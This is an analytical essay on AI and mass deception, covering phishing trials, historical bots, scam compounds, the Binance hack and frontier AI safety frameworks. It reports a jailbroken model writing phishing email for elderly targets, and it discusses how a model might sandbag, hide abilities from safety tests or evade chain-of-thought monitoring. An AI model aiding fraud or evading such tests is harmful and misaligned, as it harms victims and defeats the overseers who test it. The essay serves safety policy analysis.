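| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, then checked by a person | 56% |

Software searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write them an individual email. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, inviting students from any discipline to apply for research positions. This email was in effect a script, and it did as well as the AI's tailored messages. Ordinary spam scored low, which shows that a relevant offer works much better than an irrelevant one, whoever writes it.

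The groups were so small that the tie could hide a real difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction. A single email also suited these recipients unusually well, because nearly all were students or researchers. Heiding and colleagues doubt that one text would work as well on a larger and more varied group, where a tool that writes to each person separately should have the advantage.

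The researchers also see rapid progress in the models. They judged that 71 per cent of the AI emails in 2024 needed no changes, compared with 25 per cent of a set from 2023. But they rated the text themselves and did not test the older emails on the same people. The comparison therefore shows that models had become able to work without human editing, which saves labour, but not that recipients clicked more often.

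*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a later trial on a more vulnerable group, 108 older volunteers in California, who were each sent one to three AI-written emails. Meta AI wrote one of the emails without refusal or warning, even though the request stated its malicious purpose, and some recipients clicked on the link. Because AI wrote all the emails, the trial can't show whether older people would have clicked on a stock message just as often.

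AI can also help the people who receive such emails. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious emails were, it caught 97 per cent of 363 phishing messages and wrongly flagged none of the genuine ones. But the test included only 18 genuine emails, too few to show whether a filter would wrongly block one in a hundred, a rate that would annoy most users.

The clearest advantage of AI in the 2024 trial was its cost. When Heiding and colleagues did the AI's work by hand for four people, finding the information and writing the email took about 34 minutes per person. The automated version cost about four cents per person. For 1,000 people, that would be roughly 570 hours of skilled work by hand, or $40 with AI. Compared with the experts' single email, AI saves almost nothing, since sending the same text to 1,000 students takes hardly more work than sending it to 25.

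## What the cases have in common and what they do not show

The table sets the historical cases side by side. Its last column matters because reaching people is not the same as deceiving them.

| Case | What the software did | What people or platforms supplied | Reach | What anyone measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Turned users' sentences into questions | The therapist's role and users' own interpretations | Unknown in the 1960s; hundreds of judges in later tests | Belief: judges chose ELIZA as human in 22–23% of five-minute tests |
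| Ashley Madison | Sent stock greetings | Staff-written profiles, real women's photographs, the site's inbox and paywall | About 20 million male accounts | Contact and payment |
| Facebook socialbots | Sent friend requests and posted random quotations | Hand-made accounts and, later, mutual friends | 8,570 requests | Contact: 3,055 people accepted |
| Twitter socialbots | Followed users, reposted tweets and generated a few | Photographs and other people's words | 600 targeted users | Contact: 1,952 accounts followed them |
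| Net neutrality comments | Filed comments in bulk | Real and invented names, an open comment form | One regulator, the press and the public | Nearly 18 million fake comments, but not belief |
| Internet Research Agency | Very little beyond Twitter's own distribution | Hundreds of employees, and users who retweeted them | An estimated 32 million Americans could have seen a post | Exposure, opinions and votes, but not belief |
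| Advance-fee emails | Sent the first message | People who answered replies | Unknown | Neither belief nor payment |
| Romance-baiting scams | Ran fake investment sites and, recently, translated and drafted messages | Forced workers and senior staff | Unknown; one worker targeted about 50,000 people in a month | Payment, indirectly: billions of dollars a year in traced cryptocurrency |

Only the ELIZA tests measured belief directly, and their judges knew they might be talking to a program. In the other cases, readers have to use clicks, payments or comments to infer how many people were fooled. The inference is most reliable for romance-baiting, because hardly anyone knowingly puts savings into a fake investment. It is least reliable for Twitter, where some followers may have been bots.

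### What the operators relied on

Contacting one more person cost most of these operators almost nothing, so they could succeed even if most people ignored them. The people who responded were largely self-selected. Ashley Madison's customers had joined to meet women, and anyone who answered an email about a stranger's millions was probably more trusting than most recipients. The FCC is an exception, because a regulator that opens a consultation accepts whatever comments it receives.

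The software also benefited from trust in real people. A bot's friend request looked safer when it showed a mutual friend, and a fake comment carried a real citizen's name. Operators asked for little at first, such as a click or a reply, so people had no reason to investigate.

The cases differ most in what happened after first contact. Ashley Madison's bots usually stopped messaging a man once he had paid. In advance-fee and romance-baiting scams, people took over well before the victim sent any money. No simple program in the table led a victim from first contact to a ruinous loss on its own.

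### The argument from history

Someone who thinks that capability matters little could argue from these cases as follows:

1. Weak systems took part in deceiving very many people.
2. Something other than the quality of the conversation was the bottleneck.
3. That bottleneck remains as models improve.
4. So deception risk depends little on capability.

The conclusion is close to the strong claim, and it doesn't quite follow even if all three premises are true. The record contains only deceptions that were possible with weak tools and hired labour. A better model might make other kinds possible, with different bottlenecks, and the record doesn't cover deception of overseers. A defender can reply that people mostly use new technology for old frauds, as they used email for the Spanish prisoner letter. That reply is fair for fraud but less convincing for a swarm of accounts that adapt to each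 reader, which has no close precedent.

Premise 1 is true, largely because it requires only that weak systems "took part in" the deception. They did take part in the romance-baiting scams, but people did most of the talking.

A bigger problem for premise 2 is that most of these cases are well known because they succeeded. Operations that needed better conversation than a script could provide would have failed early or never started, and nobody would have written about them. We therefore can't conclude from the known cases that a script is always enough.

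Some of the evidence was not selected because the deception succeeded. The Facebook and Twitter researchers planned their experiments in advance and reported the accounts they lost. The Internet Research Agency had fluent human writers and still had no measurable effect on opinions, so good conversation wasn't enough in that case. But these examples all come from social media, where the operator wanted a click or a small change of opinion, so they offer little evidence about frauds that take weeks.

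### Whether the bottleneck stays

Labour is the main difficulty for premise 3. The compounds had workers who could hold a convincing conversation, but only a limited number of them. Premise 2 is then true in the narrow sense that quality wasn't scarce, but a model that supplies the same quality in any quantity still removes the limit on labour.

The economics of online crime gives mixed evidence here. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, describes criminals who prey on ordinary internet users as tightly constrained, because their gains are finite, their attacks cost something, and they have to expect a profit. They therefore need either attacks whose costs don't grow much with the number of targets or an efficient way to find viable targets in a large population. Fluency is not among these requirements, which supports premise 2. Yet a model that can hold thousands of conversations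 helps with both, since it makes each conversation cheap and can use the early exchanges to identify viable targets.

The defender's best answer is that something other than conversation would soon limit the number of victims. Suppose a gang's senior staff can take money from 50 victims a month, but its chat workers deliver only 40. Unlimited conversation would raise the number of victims by only a quarter, because the senior staff couldn't handle more. If the chat workers deliver only ten, unlimited conversation would raise the number fivefold. The Myanmar division's staffing figures don't show which of these situations it was in.

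Captive labour was still cheaper than a model when insiders described the compounds, but syndicates have other reasons to automate. In November 2024, a syndicate's AI specialist told Gressel and colleagues why it used language models: "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing." Relying on captives also limits how large an operation can grow, because a compound needs guards, food and compliant local officials.

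The quality of the conversation clearly limits how often alert people are deceived. Judges who were looking for a machine usually spotted ELIZA, but more often than not they took GPT-4.5 with a persona for the human. An operator can avoid alert people as long as unsuspecting ones are plentiful. That becomes harder if publicity makes the public warier, or if the person with access to the money is paid to be careful.

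If platforms keep learning to catch old methods, operators may need better software just to do as much damage as before. But many defences do not depend on how well the operator writes. Freezing a bank account, for example, stops a fraudster however convincing their messages are.

Advance-fee fraud, an old scheme, has survived two decades of spam filters and jokes about Nigerian princes. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 7,762 complaints of advance-fee fraud and $156 million in losses. People aged 60 and over lost $68 million to it in 2023, $42 million in 2024 and $66 million in 2025, with no clear trend. But the category covers any payment made in the hope of getting something more valuable, and a complaint doesn't show whether the scammer's story was crude or polished.

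Premise 3 is therefore the weakest step. It is plausible where operators run short of accounts, access to banks or the public's attention, but doubtful where they run short of people to do the talking. The scarcest of these varies from one fraud to another and can change when prices change.

### The theft from Binance

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. The theft is hard to fit into any general view of deception and capability, because it depended on patiently deceiving very few people.

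According to Binance's own report, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for the exchange's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters story, adds that the hackers had advertised their version so that it appeared above the real one in a search engine's results. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the hackers had learned what he did and whom he worked with.

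In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, heard on a recruitment platform from a supposed project director at a company that didn't exist. The engineer went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the "chief executive", and then downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software. On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start the theft. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes and were still moving money out almost four hours later. Binance said about $2.85 billion had since been frozen or intercepted.

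In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that little was new in the hackers' methods except their use of the victim's AI. "None of it required a model," he said of the other steps, which relied on a poisoned software tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that gave developers too much power.

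Segal may well be right about what the attack required, but the hackers could have used more than it required. He acknowledged that there is no public information about how elaborate the fake employer was. His company also sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, summarises a Bloomberg report in which other experts suspect that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets, find weaknesses and trick employees. Nobody has confirmed this for Binance. Both views could be correct, since a team of people can do all three tasks without AI, only more slowly.

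The deception resembles the mass cases in some respects. The engineer was already looking for a job, so he was receptive, and the recruitment platform made the stranger look more credible. Answering a recruiter's message takes little effort, and Segal points out that running unfamiliar code is a normal part of a coding interview. The hackers therefore did not need to justify an odd request. Security experts had warned about fake interviews for years, but familiarity with the trick offered limited protection.

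The reach doesn't fit, because by Binance's account the hackers had to fool only two people, and they spent months on it. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains why this can still be profitable. It separates attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach from attacks that take effort for each target. An attacker of the second kind reaches far fewer people, so he needs targets worth much more than average and a way to identify them. He does best when a few people hold most of the value. A handful of engineers with access to an exchange's wallets fit this description very well, and the first infected computer helped the hackers identify them.

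A better model could also matter here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a round of sham interviews takes 200 hours of skilled work at $50 an hour and succeeds once in 50 attempts. Each success costs $500,000, so the method is worth using only against targets that would yield more. If software did the same work for $100 an attempt, a success would cost $5,000, and the clerk who pays a small company's suppliers would be worth deceiving too. The theft from Binance might have looked exactly the same with such software, but more people would be targeted in the same way.

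Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to strengthen such attacks greatly, and the arithmetic above gives one reason to agree. But the attack required more than conversation, which gives a reason for doubt. Segal notes that running the malicious coding test in a disposable virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, would defeat it even if the engineer suspected nothing. Tighter permissions would also have helped. A more persuasive recruiter would not get past either safeguard, although a model that was also good at hacking might.

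Like romance-baiting, the Binance theft supports the weak claim only in the sense that the machines may have contributed little, since the people were highly capable. It also shows that judging risk by the number of people reached can be misleading. The amount stolen was more than a third of all online fraud losses reported to the FBI for 2025. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Bloomberg that North Korea had taken about as much in one evening as in the previous six years. Such extreme thefts are a poor guide to the typical attack, but a few can cause larger losses than hundreds of thousands of ordinary frauds.

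### What reported losses can show

If capability strongly affected fraud, one might expect losses to jump as language models spread. The FBI received just over a million internet crime complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. Fraud accounted for 452,868 of the complaints and $17.7 billion of the losses.

Reported losses were already rising quickly before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They grew by about 64 per cent in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2022, then by 21, 33 and 26 per cent in the next three years. This is some evidence against a sudden effect of AI, but it isn't strong, because the pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom probably inflated the earlier figures, and losses rose by more in dollars in 2025 ($4.3 billion) than in 2022 ($3.4 billion). The totals also depend on which victims report their losses.

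The FBI marked $893 million in losses from 22,364 complaints as AI-related. This was 4.3 per cent of total losses, though the share varies by type of crime.

| Type of crime | Reported losses | Marked AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
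| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Advance-fee fraud | $156 million | $1.6 million | 1.1% |

In business email compromise, criminals impersonate a supplier or an executive to divert a company's payments.

These shares could be too high or too low. The FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI. A complaint from a man who bought fake stock in an AI company could therefore count, even if a person wrote every message he received. This may partly explain why investment fraud has the highest share.

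The label also misses victims who never learn that a model was involved. The FBI thinks this is common, and cites the fact that only $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud was marked AI-related. But the gap would be the same if AI had played no part in the rest. Accounts from inside the compounds are better evidence. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues about their daily use of ChatGPT, and the FBI says that Southeast Asian criminal enterprises using forced labour carry out most cryptocurrency investment scams, in which people lost $7.2 billion in 2025. If those insiders are at all typical, AI had some part in far more than the 7 per cent of investment losses marked AI-related.

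Even a perfectly applied label would not measure uplift. If a worker asks ChatGPT to polish a message, the whole loss counts as AI-related, even though he might have got the money with his own draft. The label is also too new to show a trend, and the report's three-year comparison for older victims has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024.

Attempts to correct for unreported crime don't solve the problem. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate that puts true losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $80.7 billion involving cryptocurrency and $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Each of these figures is about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the federation appears to have multiplied the FBI's figures by a single number. That would leave the AI share of losses at 4.3 per cent, with the same errors as the FBI's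 figure.

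## What the cases imply for capability thresholds

Most frontier AI companies decide when a model needs extra safeguards by testing what it can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. Every policy METR studied for the first edition in 2024 used capability thresholds. This approach suits biological weapons, because a lack of expertise stops most people who might want to make one. It suits mass deception less well, because operators have deceived people at scale with stock greetings and copied names. Whether companies should therefore do without thresholds for deception depends on whom the model would deceive.

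### The public and the overseers

An operator who deceives the public needs to fool only a few of the people they reach. Ashley Madison's bots contacted about 20 million male accounts, so even if 99 per cent of those men had seen through them, the bots would have fooled 200,000. A model that deceives its overseers has to succeed nearly every time. If a model hiding a dangerous ability has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in each safety test, its chance of getting through 300 independent tests without revealing it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

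Real tests aren't fully independent, and a tester may mistake a slip for an ordinary error. But the model also needs abilities that no dating bot had. It has to detect that it is being tested, work out what the testers hope to see and behave accordingly while experts look for contradictions. If the experts read its reasoning as well as its answers, it has to hide its intentions in both.

The historical cases are therefore poor evidence about this second danger. PARRY is a partial exception because it fooled psychiatrists, but those who judged its transcripts couldn't question it. An engineer who approves a model's code after a quick skim may be no better able to detect deception than they were. Crude deception might get past careless oversight, but that doesn't show that a weak model could deceive its way through a careful test.

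### How OpenAI graded persuasion and then dropped it

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, and OpenAI worried that a model could produce any persuasive material within its ability at almost no cost. It therefore graded models by the level of human persuasion they could match.

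| Level | Persuasive effect | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like reading a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with a random person | A significant aid to typical scams, biased journalism and get-out-the-vote campaigns |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
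| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Under its framework, OpenAI could release any model that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. That would have included a model that gave scammers the equivalent of "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce", which is how OpenAI described the medium level and roughly how one could describe a romance-baiting compound.

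Ashley Madison's bots would have scored low at best on the scale, because "how r u?" is less persuasive than even a bad article. That low score is less of a flaw than it seems, since a model that could only write greetings would have added nothing to what a dating site could already do. The scale works worst at the medium level, where the writing is ordinary but may save a great deal of labour.

Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. In the announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. To be tracked under the new version, a risk has to meet five criteria:

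1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Tests of the capability can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could cause the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021.
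5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria" but did not say which ones they fail. The most likely one is severity, because OpenAI mentions its definition of severe harm in the same sentence. The $20.9 billion in online crime losses reported to the FBI for 2025 is about a tenth of $200 billion, the least that the definition's "hundreds of billions" could mean. Even the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of true losses, $148.2 billion, is below that, and AI played no part in much of it. Deception could do severe harm in other ways, for example by deciding an election, but the study of the Internet Research Agency's tweets gives little reason to think that campaign came close to doing that.

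Persuasion may also fail the fifth criterion, since fraud losses build up over months and banks can respond in the meantime. It is also doubtful whether persuasion is measurable, because a shift on an attitude scale is a weak predictor of how much harm a model would do.

The historical cases bear most directly on OpenAI's criterion that a risk be net new. Mass deception existed before 2021, including millions of fake comments and compounds full of scam workers. But the criterion also covers cost and the kind of attacker. With the tools of 2021, one person with a few hundred dollars could not have run long courtship frauds on the same scale as a gang with hundreds of captives. If a model makes that possible, the risk is net new by OpenAI's wording.

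### The dispute over dropping persuasion

OpenAI's main defence is that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It points to its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. Such records could help expose a faked video, but they would do little to protect a man exchanging typed messages with someone posing as his girlfriend.

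Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but says this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He objects that persuasion is no longer even a research category, the label OpenAI gives to risks that it studies but doesn't yet track. His argument is strongest when he points to the old critical level, which described a model that could convince almost anyone of anything. No operator in the historical cases could do that, so those cases can't show that such a model would add little harm. The persuasion experiments suggest that this ability is a long way off, since even the best combination of techniques was expected to move people by only about 16 points out of 100. But OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a research category with little effort, since the label mainly commits the company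 to keep studying a risk.

Dropping the lower levels is easier to defend. Ordinary people can already write at the medium level, so a model mostly adds cheap labour there, which a persuasion score doesn't measure.

Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion from a core risk to a wider matter for society and regulators, or else folding it into its existing arrangements. He was describing the change more than defending it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, was more positive about the new framework as a whole and found it clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. His praise for its structure doesn't settle whether it should cover persuasion.

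Fortune also reported a complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models trained further for a particular purpose). This would be a serious gap if OpenAI tracked persuasion again, because further training made small models considerably more persuasive in the experiments.

### Manipulation in the other frameworks

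OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers four systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion or undermine democracy, and do not include fraud. OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It believes that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing models beforehand.

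Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets a capability level for manipulation, which Google calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with people, and if this would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google argues against very costly protection for such a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself.

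Google's definition fits a chatbot better than it fits the way scam compounds use models. When a worker pastes a reply from ChatGPT into a chat with a victim, only the worker interacts with the model. A developer that tests only how far its chatbot can shift its user's beliefs would miss this kind of help.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None covers deceiving the public, because Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. According to Anthropic's transparency page, its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers harmful manipulation and uses tiers. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both assess manipulation in documents written for regulators, but leave it out of their policies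 on the dangers they consider most serious.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice probably explains much of this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies following the Code's safety chapter must always assess. The Code is voluntary and leaves companies to write their own criteria for acceptable risk. But according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the analysis of every systemic risk includes both model evaluations and monitoring after release. OpenAI's preference for monitoring over testing is somewhat at odds with using both.

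The companies that signed the Code were still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios at a taskforce meeting described in CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Until they agree on some, they may mean quite different things by "acceptable".

### What counts as added harm

Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI, and the historical cases help describe that world. Operators could already contact tens of millions of people, file fake comments for about 50 cents each and run long frauds with captive workers. They could not hold thousands of convincing conversations at once without paying or forcing people to do it. A developer estimating uplift should therefore give little weight to extra messages and more to extra conversations.

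The choice of baseline can also hide harm. Suppose a gang takes $40 million a year without generative AI and $60 million with any one of five equally good models. Against Google's baseline, the added harm is $20 million a year. But if only one developer withdrew its model, the gang would switch to another and still take $60 million. If each developer used that scenario as its baseline, all five could conclude that their models are harmless.

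Google's framework defines the capability level by comparison with a world without generative AI, but Google may also consider what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, although it has to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic has to acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Anthropic's rule is the better one for deception, because scammers already have several suitable models.

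### Losses spread over many victims

The only numerical test in OpenAI's definition of systemic risk is whether a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". The Binance theft would easily meet that test if a model had contributed, since the hackers took about $6.3 billion in a single attack. Victims reported losing even more to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, $7.2 billion, but through a great many separate frauds.

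Suppose a gang uses a model to take $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, for a total of $2 billion. This would pass the test only if the model helped take the money from more than 50,000 of them in a single incident. OpenAI could count the gang's whole operation as one incident. It could also act even if the test isn't met, because the test is only one example of what the definition includes. But if 100 unconnected gangs each took $20 million, none would pass the test, even if OpenAI counted each gang's whole operation as one incident.

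There is a reasonable case for concentrating on single incidents, because harm that arrives in small amounts gives warning. A company can respond after the first thousand victims of a fraud, but not after an engineered pandemic has begun. However, someone has to add up the total, which is difficult when a developer sees only its own users, a bank sees only its own customers, and many victims report nothing. A limit on a model's total contribution over a year would fit fraud better, although the problems with the FBI's AI label show how hard that contribution would be to calculate.

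### Alternatives to capability thresholds

A developer could measure **cost per victim**, which is an operator's total spending divided by the number of people it defrauds. Suppose a gang spends $50,000 a month on chat workers and $30,000 on accounts, senior staff and money laundering, and defrauds 20 people. Its cost per victim is $4,000. If a model does the chatting for $5,000 and the number of victims stays the same, the cost per victim falls to $1,750. That is a drop of just over half, although the cost of chatting fell by 90%, because the gang's other expenses haven't changed.

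This measure counts the saved labour that a persuasion score misses. OpenAI already has a similar threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". An equivalent for fraud could be whether a model removes the need for chat workers. A developer could then cross the threshold just by cutting its prices, which would be strange if the threshold were only meant to test capability, but sensible if it were meant to test harm.

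The cost of defrauding people is harder to measure. Researchers can't do it to find out, and the simulated targets in the dating-site experiment *Cheap Date?* agreed to everything. Insiders' accounts are more realistic, but they come from people who have escaped or taken risks to talk, often long after the methods they describe have changed.

Scale of deployment is one factor Google considers, because a small private release may be much less risky than a large public one. But the number of users is a poor guide to the risk of fraud. The Myanmar division had about 260 people working on the first two stages of its scams, far fewer than the users of a popular chatbot. A limit on how many conversations one customer can run at once would affect such an operator more directly. It would also affect honest companies that use models for customer service, and the operator could spread its work over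 several accounts.

Misuse monitoring can catch an operator regardless of how capable the model is. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used the company's model, Claude, to run fake accounts and news sites. The company responded by gathering its scattered rules on deception into one section, which took effect on 12 November. The rules cover political and commercial deception, and apply to people who build tools for influence campaigns as well as those who run them.

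A rule would be hard to enforce with existing content filters, which miss the friendly conversation in romance-baiting. A developer might do better by looking across conversations, since one customer posing as forty different girlfriends is much more suspicious than any single message. But the developer can't monitor an open model running on a scammer's own computer, and all 21 successful attempts in *Cheap Date?* used open models.

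Controls on payments and accounts have the widest effect on mass fraud because they work whether the fraudster uses a script, a captive worker or an open model. Changes to a website can do the same for public comments. For example, regulations.gov stopped adding commenters' claimed numbers to its totals.

These controls inconvenience honest customers. If a bank delays the most suspicious 1 per cent of 1,000,000 transfers and 500 of those are frauds, it also delays 9,500 honest transfers. An AI company can't impose such controls through its own safety framework, because banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and platforms decide whether to adopt them. The controls are less useful against influence campaigns, which may need accounts but don't need payments from the people they deceive.

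A law can also require chatbots to tell users that they are AI, as the EU's has since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). This could stop a company like Ashley Madison's owner, which regulators can find and fine, but a criminal compound would ignore the rule. A fixed script may also be too simple to count as AI under the law.

### Thresholds for deceiving overseers

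Capability thresholds make more sense for a model that might deceive its overseers, because a weak model can't hide from careful testers however much money its operator has. Google sets one for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it can discover and use details of its setting and get around basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from using the model internally, and if necessary adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

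OpenAI describes the three loss-of-control tiers in its governance framework as largely exploratory. Each tier combines concealment with the ability to work independently.

| Tier | Ability to conceal | Ability to work independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Completes complex tasks, but not as well as an expert |
| 2 | Reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitoring of its chain of thought | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks |
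| 3 | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects |

The 2023 framework put tests for deception under persuasion. The 2025 version has two research categories that fit this danger better: "sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving or colluding with the systems that monitor it. Stein-Perlman considered the new attention to misaligned models inside the company a great improvement, but thought the proposed safeguards against them inadequate.

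Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends as much on circumstances as on ability. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate" capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. A fairly capable model that helps train its successor could therefore cross the threshold, while a more capable one in a sealed test environment might not.

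A model able to hide its abilities could hide them from the tests for all these thresholds. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. If a model is sandbagging, OpenAI plans either to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit on its abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but concedes that these abilities may be stronger, and awareness of testing more common, than the company believes.

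Testers can check their methods by training a model to hide a known ability, then asking colleagues who don't know what the ability is to find it. If the colleagues fail, finding no hidden abilities in the next real model is much weaker evidence that it has none.
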